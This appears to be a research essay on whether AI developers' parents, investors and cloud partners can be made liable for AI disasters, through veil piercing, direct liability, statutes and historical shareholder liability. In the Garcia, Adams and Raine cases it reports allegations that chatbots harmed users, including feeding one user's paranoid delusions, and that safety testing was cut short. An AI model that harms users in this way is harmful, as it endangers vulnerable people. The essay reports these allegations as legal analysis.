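A technology company worth $3 trillion might wholly own an AI subsidiary with $100 billion in assets. If the subsidiary caused a disaster with $1 trillion of damage, full ownership, shared directors and approval of the budget would not be enough to make the parent pay the remaining $900 billion. In *Fletcher v. Atex* (1995), people who said that Atex's keyboards had injured them sued its parent, Kodak. Kodak managed Atex's cash, approved its major spending and had its own people on the board. A federal appeals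 court, applying Delaware law, found all this typical of a parent and its subsidiary.

An AI subsidiary might be less separate from its parent than the keyboard maker was. The parent might supply it with free chips, move researchers freely between the two companies and put new models straight into its own products. Those facts would strengthen a claim in California that the two were one enterprise. But the parent could cheaply weaken the claim by writing contracts with the subsidiary and charging it market prices. The $100 billion would count heavily against any claim of injustice, because a company with that much money is plainly not a sham. Veil piercing therefore works badly where limited liability is most worrying, which is when a well-funded company does more damage than any company could pay for.

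The invented developer's strategic investor is even less likely to be held liable. With 27% of the shares and no power over the board, it does not dominate the developer. Its contracts to supply computing power give it influence, but driving a hard bargain with a customer does not end the customer's separate legal existence. A single-enterprise claim would probably fail too, because the two companies are not under common control. The nonprofit that owns 26% would be more exposed if it chose the directors, as the OpenAI Foundation does. But victims would also have to show that the nonprofit had misused its power, and it has little money to pay them.

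Victims would have their best chance of piercing the veil if the developer set up a thinly funded subsidiary to train and release its riskiest models. Suppose the subsidiary has $1 billion, rents its chips from the developer and passes its revenue back every month, and the finance department writes in an email that this will keep lawsuits away from the main company. Those facts would come close to what even Delaware requires for piercing. After a $1 trillion disaster, victims would collect $1 billion from the subsidiary, and piercing would let them also collect the $500 billion recoverable from the developer. To reach the strategic investor, they would have to pierce a second veil, between the developer and its own shareholders, and would probably fail.

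A careful developer would leave no such email. It might also give the subsidiary $20 billion of insurance and let it keep some revenue, to make it look like the well-insured trucking company in *Radaszewski*. If the court then refused to pierce the veil, the victims would collect about $21 billion instead of $501 billion. Veil piercing works well against crude evasion, but a developer may be able to avoid it with a few billion dollars and a good lawyer.

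### The claim against Character.AI's founders

Families have already tried to use veil piercing against the people behind an AI company. Parents in Florida and Texas sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to AI characters, for harming their children. Miller (2025) reported in *Parents aim to pierce 'corporate veil,' hold Character.AI founders liable* that they also tried to make the company's co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, personally liable by arguing that the company was their alter ego, which is another name for the domination test.

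A young company with a few powerful founders is a more promising target than a listed developer, but founding and leading a company does not make it their alter ego. The families would have needed evidence that the founders had disregarded the company's separateness and that leaving its debts with the company would be unjust. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so the courts made no final ruling on the question.

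Miller compares the claim with the Federal Trade Commission's pursuit of executives at companies such as Amazon. The comparison is imperfect because the commission can usually proceed against executives who took part in an unlawful practice, or who knew of it and had authority to stop it, without showing that they treated the company as their own. Founders can likewise be liable for torts they commit themselves, and victims who can prove such a tort don't need to pierce the veil. Direct claims against parents and partners such as Google and Microsoft also rest on the defendant's own conduct.

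### California's vetoed clause

Legislators can also write a piercing rule into an AI law. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities and impose joint and several liability on affiliated entities" in some cases. The rule applied if the affiliates had designed their corporate structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the structure was likely to frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or a court order.

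The bill used the word "shall", so courts would have had to use the power once both conditions were met. *California Passes Leading AI Safety Bill, Awaits Governor Approval*, a law-firm summary by Acheson, Chou and Epstein, instead described the power as optional.

The clause would have helped most against thinly capitalised subsidiaries. The state would have had to prove why the developer chose that structure and how it affected recovery, but not that the developer dominated the subsidiary or neglected its paperwork. Keeping proper accounts and holding separate board meetings would therefore have been a much weaker defence. A large parent that had bought an independent AI company years earlier for ordinary business reasons would probably still have escaped liability, because it had not built the structure to avoid it. Companies could also have disputed the meaning of "unreasonably", since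 limiting liability is the normal purpose of forming a subsidiary.

The California Legislature did not define "affiliated entities". A parent and its subsidiary would surely have counted, and so would companies with the same owner. A 27% investor could have argued that it was not an affiliate, and that it had bought shares in an existing company rather than designed a structure to escape its debts.

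Only the state attorney general could also have sued under the section containing the clause. The attorney general could have recovered damages as well as penalties, which for a first violation ran up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million if that computing power cost $1 billion. Victims bringing their own tort claims would still have had to rely on ordinary veil piercing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models.

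### New York's disappearing clause

New York legislators copied the Californian wording almost exactly into early versions of the RAISE Act, but the clause did not survive.

| Version | Date | Piercing clause |
|---|---|---|
| A6453, the Assembly's original | 5 March 2025 | Yes |
| S6953-A, the Senate's first amended version | 3 June 2025 | Yes |
| A6453-B, which both houses passed | Passed 12 June 2025 | No |
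| S8828, the replacement text | 2026 | No |

The New York State Assembly's original version of the RAISE Act and the New York State Senate's first amended version contain the same two conditions as SB 1047. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced* describes the Assembly's first amended version, A6453-A, in similar terms. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, the Senate printed its second amended version on 9 June, six days after the first. The matching Assembly text, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), passed without the clause containing these conditions.

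Some commentary nevertheless describes the clause as law. Palfreyman (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*, wrote that the act lets regulators pierce the corporate veil when a company structures itself in bad faith, and also listed protections for whistleblowers and a ban on contracts that shift liability. All three provisions were in the earlier versions but not in A6453-B, so Palfreyman probably relied on an outdated text. Readers commenting on Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) noticed that the Senate's website offered an old version of the bill for download, so the mistake would have been easy to make.

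Removing the clause probably made little difference to disaster victims. Even under the original text, the attorney general could seek only penalties and court orders, although the clause mentioned damages. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 5% of a developer's total training costs, which would be $500 million for a developer that had spent $10 billion. The New York State Senate's replacement text lowered that maximum to $1 million, and very few developers would set up a shell company to avoid a penalty of that size. The replacement text also gives victims no right to sue.

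### Who counts as an affiliate

The replacement text still uses the word "affiliate", but now for New York's $500 million revenue test. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. California's 2025 law on frontier models, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, uses the same wording and a similar revenue test. Neither test makes an affiliate liable for harm the developer causes.

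The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make some parent companies strictly liable as developers themselves, based on a test of day-to-day managerial authority. Victims would not have to show abuse of the company form, so a developer that set up a subsidiary with little capital and directed the subsidiary's training runs would be liable even if it kept proper accounts. A sister company would probably be liable only if the same people ran the AI work at both companies.

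The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives OpenAI and Meta as examples of companies that would be liable. Meta is the simpler case, because its AI division is part of the company. A parent with a separate subsidiary could try to escape liability by leaving decisions about testing and release to the subsidiary's managers. This gives the parent a reason to supervise safety less closely, although a parent with money at stake might be best placed to do so. European competition law avoids this problem for wholly owned subsidiaries by presuming that the parent influences them.

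The same test appears in a companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would treat AI models as products. It also exempts passive investors, but companies that host or resell a defective model could be jointly liable if their own acts helped cause the harm. An investor that sold the developer's models might therefore owe damages as a distributor.

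A draft federal statute by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, defines control more widely. It covers anyone who holds at least 25% of the voting interests, can appoint a majority of the governing body, or has some other controlling influence. The hypothetical developer's 27% investor would be an affiliate if its shares carried ordinary votes. Amazon and Google would not meet the 25% test because their Anthropic shares are non-voting. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would have control because it can choose most of the directors.

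A legislature could combine that definition with SB 1047's clause. The 27% investor would then be an affiliate, but it would owe nothing unless it had helped design the developer's corporate structure to avoid liability. A developer that put its riskiest work in a thinly capitalized subsidiary to avoid liability would have to pay.

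## Holding a parent or cloud partner liable for its own conduct

Limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts, but they are still liable for their own conduct. A shareholder who drives the company's van into a pedestrian owes damages as the driver, however many shares they hold. Direct liability works the same way for parent companies and investors. Victims sue them for what they did wrong, so there is no need to pierce the corporate veil.

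Victims can sue the investor even if the developer can pay in full. The investor could not protect itself by swapping its shares for notes, because the claim does not depend on what it owns.

What a strategic investor owes for its own conduct doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Florida generally makes each careless party pay only for its own share of the fault. If a jury there put 10% of the blame for a $1 trillion disaster on the hypothetical developer's strategic investor, the investor would owe $100 billion. In a state with joint and several liability, it could owe all $500 billion of the excess damages. Under the pro rata rule, it would owe $135 billion because of its stake, even if it was blameless.

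Victims have to prove that the investor's own conduct was wrongful and helped cause the harm. Courts worked out several ways for them to do this in cases about factories, refineries and mines.

### Parents that run a plant or cut its budget

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government wanted a food company to pay for cleaning up a Michigan chemical plant that its subsidiary had once owned. The statute imposes the cost on anyone who "operated" a polluting facility. The Supreme Court held that controlling the subsidiary did not make the parent an operator. To be liable as an operator, the parent must have run the plant itself, and in particular managed or directed work connected with the pollution, such as waste disposal or compliance with environmental rules.

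Some people held posts at both companies, and the Court told judges to presume that such people act for the subsidiary when they make its decisions. It also accepted that a parent will normally supervise a subsidiary's budget, monitor its results and set general policies. The Court was less sure about G.R.D. Williams, who worked only for the parent and had a large say in the plant's environmental affairs, so it sent the case back for lower courts to examine what Williams had done. Because the ruling protected parents that stayed out of running their subsidiaries' facilities, economists have since used it to study whether subsidiaries polluted more.

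*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, so it would not decide an AI case, but a court could ask a similar question about an AI developer. If an investor's engineers chose the developer's safety tests without holding jobs at the developer, the investor would be in much the same position as Williams's employer.

A parent can also cause harm through the budget it sets for a subsidiary. Two workers died in a 1995 fire at an Illinois oil refinery. Workers' compensation law barred their families from suing the employer for negligence, so they sued its parent, Clark USA, alleging that it had forced cuts that left the refinery short of training and maintenance. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the Illinois Supreme Court let the claim proceed. It held that a parent is not liable for managing the budget badly alone, but can be liable if it imposes a business and budget strategy, carries it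 out through its own specific directions, and disregards the subsidiary's interests and the foreseeable danger to others.

A parent that told its AI subsidiary to save $2 billion would probably not be liable for what the managers chose to cut. It might be liable if it ordered them to cancel tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, in order to meet a release date. Holding an investor with a 27% stake liable is harder, because the investor can't give orders. Victims would have to show that it demanded the cancellation and that the developer gave in.

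### Parents that take on safety

English courts have gone further. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), more than 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a mining company and its parent, Vedanta, in England, alleging that the company's copper mine had polluted their water. The UK Supreme Court held that a parent owes no duty of care merely because it could control a subsidiary. The duty depends on how far the parent took over, supervised or advised on the activity that did the damage. Vedanta had published environmental standards for the whole group and described how it trained staff and enforced the standards, and the court found this enough to make it arguable that Vedanta owed the villagers a duty.

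*Okpabi v. Shell* (2021) concerned oil spills from pipelines in Nigeria. The Court of Appeal had thrown out the claim against Shell's parent company, partly because it thought group-wide policies could not create a duty. The Supreme Court disagreed and let the claim continue. It said the parent's duty depends on how far it took part in managing the activity, which may differ from what the organization chart suggests.

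Neither ruling found a parent at fault. But an English parent, Cape, had already lost at trial and on appeal in *Chandler v. Cape* (2012), a case brought by a subsidiary's former worker who had developed asbestosis. Cape knew more about asbestos than the subsidiary did and had employed a medical adviser for the whole group.

American courts apply a related rule to anyone who takes on safety work for somebody else. A company that does this work carelessly can owe damages to strangers if it made the danger worse, took over a duty that the other party owed them, or led someone to rely on its work. For example, an investor might agree to test a developer's models for biological risks, and the developer might then cancel its own tests. If the investor carelessly missed a serious danger, victims would have a good argument that the investor owed them a duty.

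### Google and Character.AI

The first substantial rulings on an AI company's backer came in the Florida suit against Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

Google had few of the usual attributes of an owner. It supplied cloud services to Character Technologies from May 2023 in return for a convertible note. In August 2024 it gave up the note, licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders. TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role* reported that Google said it had only a licence and no ownership stake. Garcia was suing Google for its own conduct, so the lack of a stake was not a complete answer to her claim, as it would be to a claim for a shareholder's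 portion of the damages.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), allowed two theories against Google to proceed. One treats it as the supplier of a component. In Florida, a component maker is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

- the component was itself defective and caused the harm;
- the maker took a substantial part in building the component into the product, this made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

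Garcia alleged that the founders first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. The judge said it would not have been enough to allege that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. Garcia also alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips, and the judge accepted this as support for the claim that Google had helped build its models into the product.

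The ruling treated Google's model technology as the component, and the chips as evidence of how closely Google had been involved. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying digital infrastructure, but the ruling is narrower than that. A cloud company that supplied only chips could argue that the chips worked as they should.

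The other theory was aiding and abetting. Garcia had to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong, that Google actually knew of it, and that Google gave substantial assistance. Failing to notice the wrong, even recklessly, does not count as knowledge. To show knowledge, Garcia could point out that in 2021 Google had refused to release LaMDA, the founders' earlier chatbot model, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google's researchers had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. The judge found it plausible that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

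The main limit on such claims comes from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack. The case arose under an anti-terrorism statute, but the Court drew on ordinary tort principles, and judges have applied its reasoning more widely. The judge in *Garcia* distinguished *Taamneh* because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs and offered them only to sophisticated customers.

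That distinction would cover most large AI computing contracts, because providers don't rent out tens of thousands of chips on the same terms as a free social media account. Knowledge is harder to prove. At this stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Google might later have shown that it or Character Technologies had fixed the problems that worried Google in 2021, which would undermine the inference that Google knew the app was defective.

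Google never had to present that evidence, because the January 2026 settlement also covered the company, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. The earlier order therefore remains one trial judge's view of what a plaintiff may allege. It does not bind other courts, and nobody established that Google did anything wrong.

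### Joint ventures

Victims could also argue that an investor and a developer were partners in a joint venture. Each partner is liable for wrongs the other commits in the course of the venture. The investor would therefore owe damages even if it had been careful, because it chose to go into business with the developer.

When deciding whether companies have formed a joint venture, courts generally look for an agreement to pursue a common business purpose, shared control over it, and shared profits and losses. Florida also requires a joint interest in the venture's property. A contract stating that the companies are not partners helps the investor, but a court can still find a joint venture.

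The cloud companies' revenue-sharing and resale deals meet some of these requirements. But taking a percentage of sales is different from agreeing to bear losses, and shared control would be hard to show. Two companies would come closer to meeting the requirements if they built a model together, had a joint committee decide when to release it, and both bore its costs.

### Microsoft and the unnamed investors in OpenAI

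In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then died by suicide. Adams's estate sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in California that December, alleging that ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's belief that people were spying on him and trying to kill him. The estate also sued unnamed OpenAI employees and investors, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025).

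According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. The estate also alleges that Microsoft benefited from selling a model it had "endorsed and helped bring to market" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The alleged approval matters much more than the benefit, because every shareholder hopes to benefit. If Microsoft could have stopped the release, the estate can argue that Microsoft shared responsibility for safety and failed to take care. If OpenAI merely told Microsoft about the launch, the estate largely loses that argument.

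In its safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for "their partnership on safe deployment", as Insurance Journal noted. This shows that Microsoft had some role, but not what the teams reviewed or whether OpenAI needed their consent.

In one respect, the case resembles a catastrophe more than Garcia's does, because Adams was a bystander harmed by someone else's use of the model, as the victims of an engineered epidemic would be. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) describes a second wrongful-death suit over the same killing.

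The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, have sued OpenAI and Altman without naming Microsoft. *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., First Amended Complaint*, also lists "John Doe Investors 1-10" as defendants, using a California procedure that lets plaintiffs sue unknown people and add their names later. The parents allege that these investors directed or pressured OpenAI to release GPT-4o in May 2024, knowing that this would shorten safety testing and override recommendations to wait. The claim resembles the one in *Forsythe*, except that these investors need not have controlled the company.

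The Raines also sue OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which they describe as responsible for the organization's safety mission and its published rules on how models should behave.

| Case | Investor or parent | What the plaintiffs allege it did | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Google | Supplied model technology and tailored cloud services while knowing of the danger | Survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025, then settled in January 2026 |
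| Adams | Microsoft | Approved GPT-4o's release knowing that testing had been cut short | No reported ruling on whether Microsoft owed a duty |
| Raine | Up to ten unnamed investors | Pressed for an early release of GPT-4o | The amended complaint identifies none of them |
| Raine | OpenAI's nonprofit parent | Set the safety mission and published the rules for models | No reported ruling on the parent's own duty |

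OpenAI's own liability is also undecided. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument, aiding and abetting claims against investors will also fail, because there will be no underlying wrong. Courts will have many chances to decide, since eight state attorneys general complaints and five private ones were filed in about a week in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

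### Five things a cloud partner might do

Suppose a terrorist uses the hypothetical developer's model to make a pathogen, and a court finds that the developer released the model carelessly. The strategic investor's exposure to liability would depend on what it had done besides investing. The table ranks five possibilities from most to least exposure.

| What the investor did | Likely claim | What victims would still have to prove | Exposure |
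|---|---|---|---|
| Put the model in its own products | Selling a defective product, or negligence | That the harm came through one of those products | High |
| Pressed for an earlier release | Directing or encouraging the developer's carelessness | That it knew testing would suffer, and that its pressure changed the date | Moderate to high |
| Sat on a joint safety board | Careless performance of safety work | That the board had real responsibility and did its job badly | Moderate |
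| Sold computing power | Aiding and abetting | That it knew of the developer's wrongdoing and gave more than routine service | Low, unless it had clear warnings |
| Only held shares | None | | Almost none |

An investor that uses the model in its own products deals with the public itself. If the terrorist used the investor's own chatbot, victims would not need to show that the investor had any influence over the developer. Many states make sellers of defective products liable alongside the manufacturer, and Florida extends this to bystanders whose injuries were foreseeable. A court would first have to treat the model as a product, as the judge in *Garcia* did for design defects in the app. The investor would not face this liability if the terrorist used the developer's app instead, because the investor's separate product would have played no part in the harm.

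Pressing for an earlier release may be just as serious but is harder to prove. Any customer might write "We would like this by June." An investor that wrote "Skip the biology tests and ship in June" would come close to giving the kind of specific direction that *Forsythe* requires, particularly if it threatened to withhold chips. Victims would need the emails, and the developer could say that it had wanted to launch in June anyway.

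A seat on a safety board ranks lower because the investor may have done what everyone would want it to do. Microsoft and OpenAI have had a joint board like this, the Deployment Safety Board. Such a board might only give advice, or a release might require its approval. An investor that could veto a release but approved it without reading the test results would move up to second place, ahead of one that had only complained about delays.

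Selling computing power helps with all of a developer's work, careful or careless. *Taamneh* protects a supplier that provides a routine service without knowing of a particular wrong. A cloud partner would be more exposed if the developer's staff told it that managers were hiding dangerous test results and it then supplied extra chips for the launch. Negligence would be a weaker claim, because a supplier usually has little control over what its customer does. The judge in *Garcia* found that Google owed a duty because the defendants had released the app and could control the risk. That reasoning would not cover a company that only rented out chips.

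A shareholder that did nothing but own shares has committed no tort, so to recover from it, victims would need one of the rules that make owners liable for the developer's debts.

Strategic investors usually have more than one role in an AI developer's business. Microsoft has held shares in OpenAI, rented it computing power, worked with it on safety and put its models in Microsoft products. A plaintiff could use the safety work to show what Microsoft knew, and the products to show that it acted on that knowledge.

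### The incentive to look away

Under several of these theories, involvement in safety increases a backer's risk of liability. An investor that reviews a developer's tests may take on a duty to the public, and the reports it reads may later prove that it knew of a danger. An investor that never asks for the reports has a better defence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a cloud company to stay off the safety board and to ask OpenAI not to acknowledge its help in future.

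The strength of this incentive depends on the amounts involved. Suppose the hypothetical developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and the strategic investor could halve that chance by spending $10 million a year to review the developer's safety tests. The review would prevent $500 million a year of expected harm. It would also save the investor $135 million a year in expected losses on its own stake, so if the investor faced no liability, it would gain $125 million a year after paying for the review.

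Now suppose that the investor can be sued for the $500 billion the developer can't pay if it reviews the tests, but not if it ignores them. With the remaining 1 in 2,000 risk, the expected cost of reviewing them is $250 million a year multiplied by the victims' chance of winning. The investor would do better to ignore the tests if that chance was above 50%. In a $5 trillion disaster, it could lose all its other assets, worth $2.73 trillion, and a chance of only about 9% would be enough to deter it from reviewing the tests. The incentive to ignore them is therefore strongest for the worst disasters, where its review would be most useful.

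Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* identifies a similar problem among developers. Fear of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies on them to do so. Investors may find it even easier to avoid learning about risks, because a developer has to know something about its own model.

In principle, the law requires only reasonable care, so an investor that reviews the tests competently should owe nothing if it misses a danger. But a jury judging the review after thousands of deaths, with the overlooked test result in front of it, might find even a competent review negligent.

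Courts also let parents take some interest in safety without becoming liable. Under *Bestfoods*, setting general policies and monitoring a subsidiary are normal for a parent. In *Muniz v. National Can Corp.* (1984), a federal appeals court refused to hold a parent responsible for a subsidiary's unsafe workplace merely because it had issued safety guidelines. An investor could probably read test summaries and ask hard questions without much risk. It would face more risk if it ran the tests itself or approved a release, though those kinds of involvement are the most likely to catch a mistake.

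Ignorance does not always protect an investor. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court treated this kind of wilful blindness as knowledge. That was a patent case, though, and an investor that never asked for reports would be harder to hold liable than one that told the developer to stop sending them. Under *Vedanta*, a parent can also be liable for failing to supervise a subsidiary after telling the public that it would.

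The most persuasive reply, at least for the big cloud companies, is that they are already exposed to liability. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to the developers' models or build them into products. A company that does this owes its own duty of care, so checking the model makes it less likely to lose a lawsuit. A venture capital fund, or a cloud company that only rents out chips, has a stronger incentive not to check.

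Legislators could weaken the incentive further. Pro rata liability would apply to a shareholder whether or not it had read the test results, and Mendelson's version of controller liability would cover an owner that had power but never used it. Ramakrishnan would have the government or neutral outside experts make sure that developers investigate their risks, so less would depend on investors asking about them. A legislature could also protect investors from liability for reviews they carried out in good faith. It would then have to define a genuine review, so that investors couldn't gain immunity just by holding a short meeting and signing a checklist.

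## Evidence from places where owners were liable for company debts

The United States has a long history of making shareholders liable for more than they invested. Shareholders in California companies were liable for company debts in proportion to their holdings until 1931, as were American Express shareholders until 1965. Shareholders in most American banks were liable for a capped amount beyond their investment until the 1930s. These cases can show whether investors still buy such shares and, for banks, whether owners take fewer risks. But they include almost no mass injuries to strangers, for which modern companies with limited liability provide better evidence.

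### California until 1931

California's first constitution, from 1849, imposed pro rata liability on shareholders. The rule covered contracts as well as torts, which made it broader than the one Hansmann and Kraakman propose. Weinstein's *Limited Liability in California* (2000) describes how it worked. A creditor could sue shareholders without first suing the company, and a shareholder who paid could not reclaim the money from the company. But creditors could waive the liability by contract, and it lapsed three years after the company took on the debt.

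The rule also applied to companies from elsewhere that did business in California. In 1914 the US Supreme Court upheld it against a New York shareholder of a New York company. This supports Hansmann and Kraakman's view that one state can apply its own rule to shareholders in another, although it does not settle where the creditors may sue. English courts, however, refused to make an English shareholder pay an English company's Californian debts. Grundfest later expected investors to exploit this gap.

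Voters began to dismantle the system in 1928. From August 1929 a company could obtain limited liability by adding "Limited" or "Ltd." to its name, and a new corporate code made limited liability general in 1931. If the old rule had been a heavy burden, shares in California companies should have risen as its end approached. Weinstein compared the monthly returns of the six California companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange with those of eight similar companies from other states. In the twelve months when the reform advanced, the California shares returned about 0.2 percentage points a month more than the others, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The published version, Weinstein (2003), *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California*, also found no evidence that prices changed.

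Companies showed little interest in the new protection. Of the six, only Southern California Edison changed its name to get it. Across the state, company name changes of all kinds fell by more than 15% in the first year, while new incorporations rose by about 2%. Pacific Lighting, another of the six, never mentioned the reform in its board minutes, although its board acted on a different amendment from the same ballot. In a later article, *Limited Liability in California 1928–31* (2005), Weinstein suggested that the lawyers had wanted the change.

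This is weak evidence about AI. The sample was only six oil companies and utilities, and investors expected the reform, so prices may have moved before the months that Weinstein tested. Lenders could also charge less when shareholders were liable for a debt, which would have offset much of the rule's cost. Most importantly, lawsuits large enough to bankrupt a big company were unheard of, and Weinstein found no mention of torts in the debate over the reform. Investors who weren't worried about owing a share of a utility's unpaid bills might worry about owing a share of a trillion-dollar judgment.

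### American Express and the salad oil

American Express shareholders came much closer to paying for a disaster. The company, which mainly sold traveller's cheques and money orders, was a joint-stock company, a kind of large partnership with tradable shares, and its shareholders had unlimited pro rata liability. According to *Limited Liability* (Carney 1998), it had as many as 25,000 shareholders, only one of whom held as much as 10% of the shares. The economist Peter Grossman (1995) studied trading in the 1950s and found that the shares changed hands regularly among a diverse group of people and that investors did not consider the shares especially risky. This counts against the view that a stock market needs limited liability to work.

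By 1963 an American Express subsidiary had issued receipts for about 805 million pounds of vegetable oil in storage tanks at Bayonne, New Jersey. The oil supposedly belonged to the trader Anthony DeAngelis, who used the receipts as collateral for loans. *Don't Leave Home Without It* (Weinstein 2005) recounts that the tanks held mostly water. DeAngelis had fitted small cylinders of oil under the openings, so that anyone who lowered a dipstick would find oil. The Census Bureau counted only 788 million pounds of soybean oil in the whole country, so checking the receipts against official statistics would have exposed the fraud.

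DeAngelis's business collapsed that November, and American Express shares fell from about $60 to $30 within days. By the end of the year, claims against the subsidiary, which had started with $100,000 of capital, were approaching $150 million. American Express's market value was then about $162 million, and later estimates of the claims were higher still. The company argued that the subsidiary's debts were not its own, but it settled to protect its reputation. The settlement cost $60 million, or $32 million after tax. American Express could afford that, so its shareholders did not have to contribute.

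Professional investors had known about the liability and bought the shares anyway. Shortly before the scandal, 25 investment companies owned 6.3% of American Express. Some funds sold in the following weeks, but others bought more while the company's own lawyers were unsure that it could pay.

American Express became an ordinary corporation in June 1965. Weinstein found that the change made the shares less risky but had little effect on their price. Even a clear rise in price would have been hard to attribute to limited liability, because incorporation also made it easier for the company to merge and raise capital.

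The American Express episode shows that diversified funds will hold shares with pro rata liability if they think they are unlikely to have to pay. Carney doubts that it shows more than that, because American Express made nothing that could injure large numbers of people and its shareholders may not have foreseen the danger. Investors in an AI developer can read about the danger in the developer's own safety reports. The claims against American Express were also about as large as its market value, whereas a $5 trillion disaster would be five times the hypothetical developer's market value.

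Joint and several liability seems to have been harder on investors. Carney cites research on Scotland, where banks with limited and unlimited liability competed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The limited banks were on average ten times as large, and the unlimited banks all switched to limited liability when they could. But another study found that unlimited banks paid their shareholders higher returns and held most of the country's banking assets, perhaps because depositors felt safer with them.

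### Double liability at American banks

Under double liability, someone who owned a bank share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to another $100 if the bank failed. *Double Liability at Early American Banks* (Bodenhorn, 2015) reports that about half the states had adopted the rule by the early 1850s. It finds that the rule was associated with more concentrated ownership but had little effect on how easily the shares traded. The national banking system of the 1860s also adopted double liability. Senator John Sherman, one of the system's architects, said it was meant to keep shareholders and directors from "engaging in hazardous operations".

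The legal process for collecting the money was fairly simple, because once a court had found a national bank insolvent, shareholders could dispute only whether they had owned the shares. But receivers of failed banks collected 50.8% of what shareholders owed, according to a 1992 study by law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller (summarized by Carney). Macey and Miller considered this a success, because many shareholders were probably insolvent themselves.

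Capping liability at the face value of their shares kept bank shareholders' bills manageable. Face value means little today, so a modern cap would need another measure. If the cap were the hypothetical developer's market value before the disaster, shareholders would owe at most another $1 trillion. That would cover the $500 billion of excess damages after a $1 trillion disaster, but only 22% of the $4.5 trillion after a $5 trillion disaster. If victims of the larger disaster collected half of what shareholders owed, as the banks' creditors did, they would receive about 11% of the excess damages.

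Studies disagree about whether double liability made banks safer. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work by Richard Grossman (not the Grossman who wrote the American Express study), Tyler Goodspeed, Kris Mitchener, Benjamin Esty, and Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson. The table gives the results for banks with ordinary limited liability, compared with banks whose shareholders owed more.

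| Study | Data | Banks with limited liability |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Grossman, 2001 | State totals, 1892–1930 | Failed more in normal times but less in crises, particularly in 1930 |
| Goodspeed, 2019 | Banks before 1863 | Failed more in the Panic of 1837; no significant difference in calm years |
| Mitchener, 2005 | County totals, 1929–1933 | No significant difference in closures |
| Esty, 1998 | 84 listed banks in three states, early twentieth century | Had riskier assets and shares |
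| Calomiris and Wilson, 2004 | About 40 listed New York City banks, 1929–1933 | Had less risky assets |
| Aldunate and colleagues, 2021 | About 4,200 state banks in the Great Depression | Got into trouble 29% more often |

Depositors' behavior may explain some of the conflict between the findings. Before deposit insurance, depositors could lose their savings when a bank failed, so they had reason to watch a bank more closely or deposit less if its shareholders had limited liability than if rich shareholders were liable for its debts. Their caution could therefore offset part of the difference in owners' incentives. State and county totals also mix large banks with small ones, and places where the Depression was severe with places where it was milder.

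Aldunate and colleagues tried to remove those differences. They matched six states that had limited liability, such as New Jersey and Missouri, with neighbours that had double liability. They kept each pair within one Federal Reserve district because the regional reserve banks responded differently to the Depression. They also chose pairs in which national banks had failed at similar rates. Because national banks had double liability everywhere, similar failure rates were a sign that local conditions were alike. They then compared state banks of similar size.

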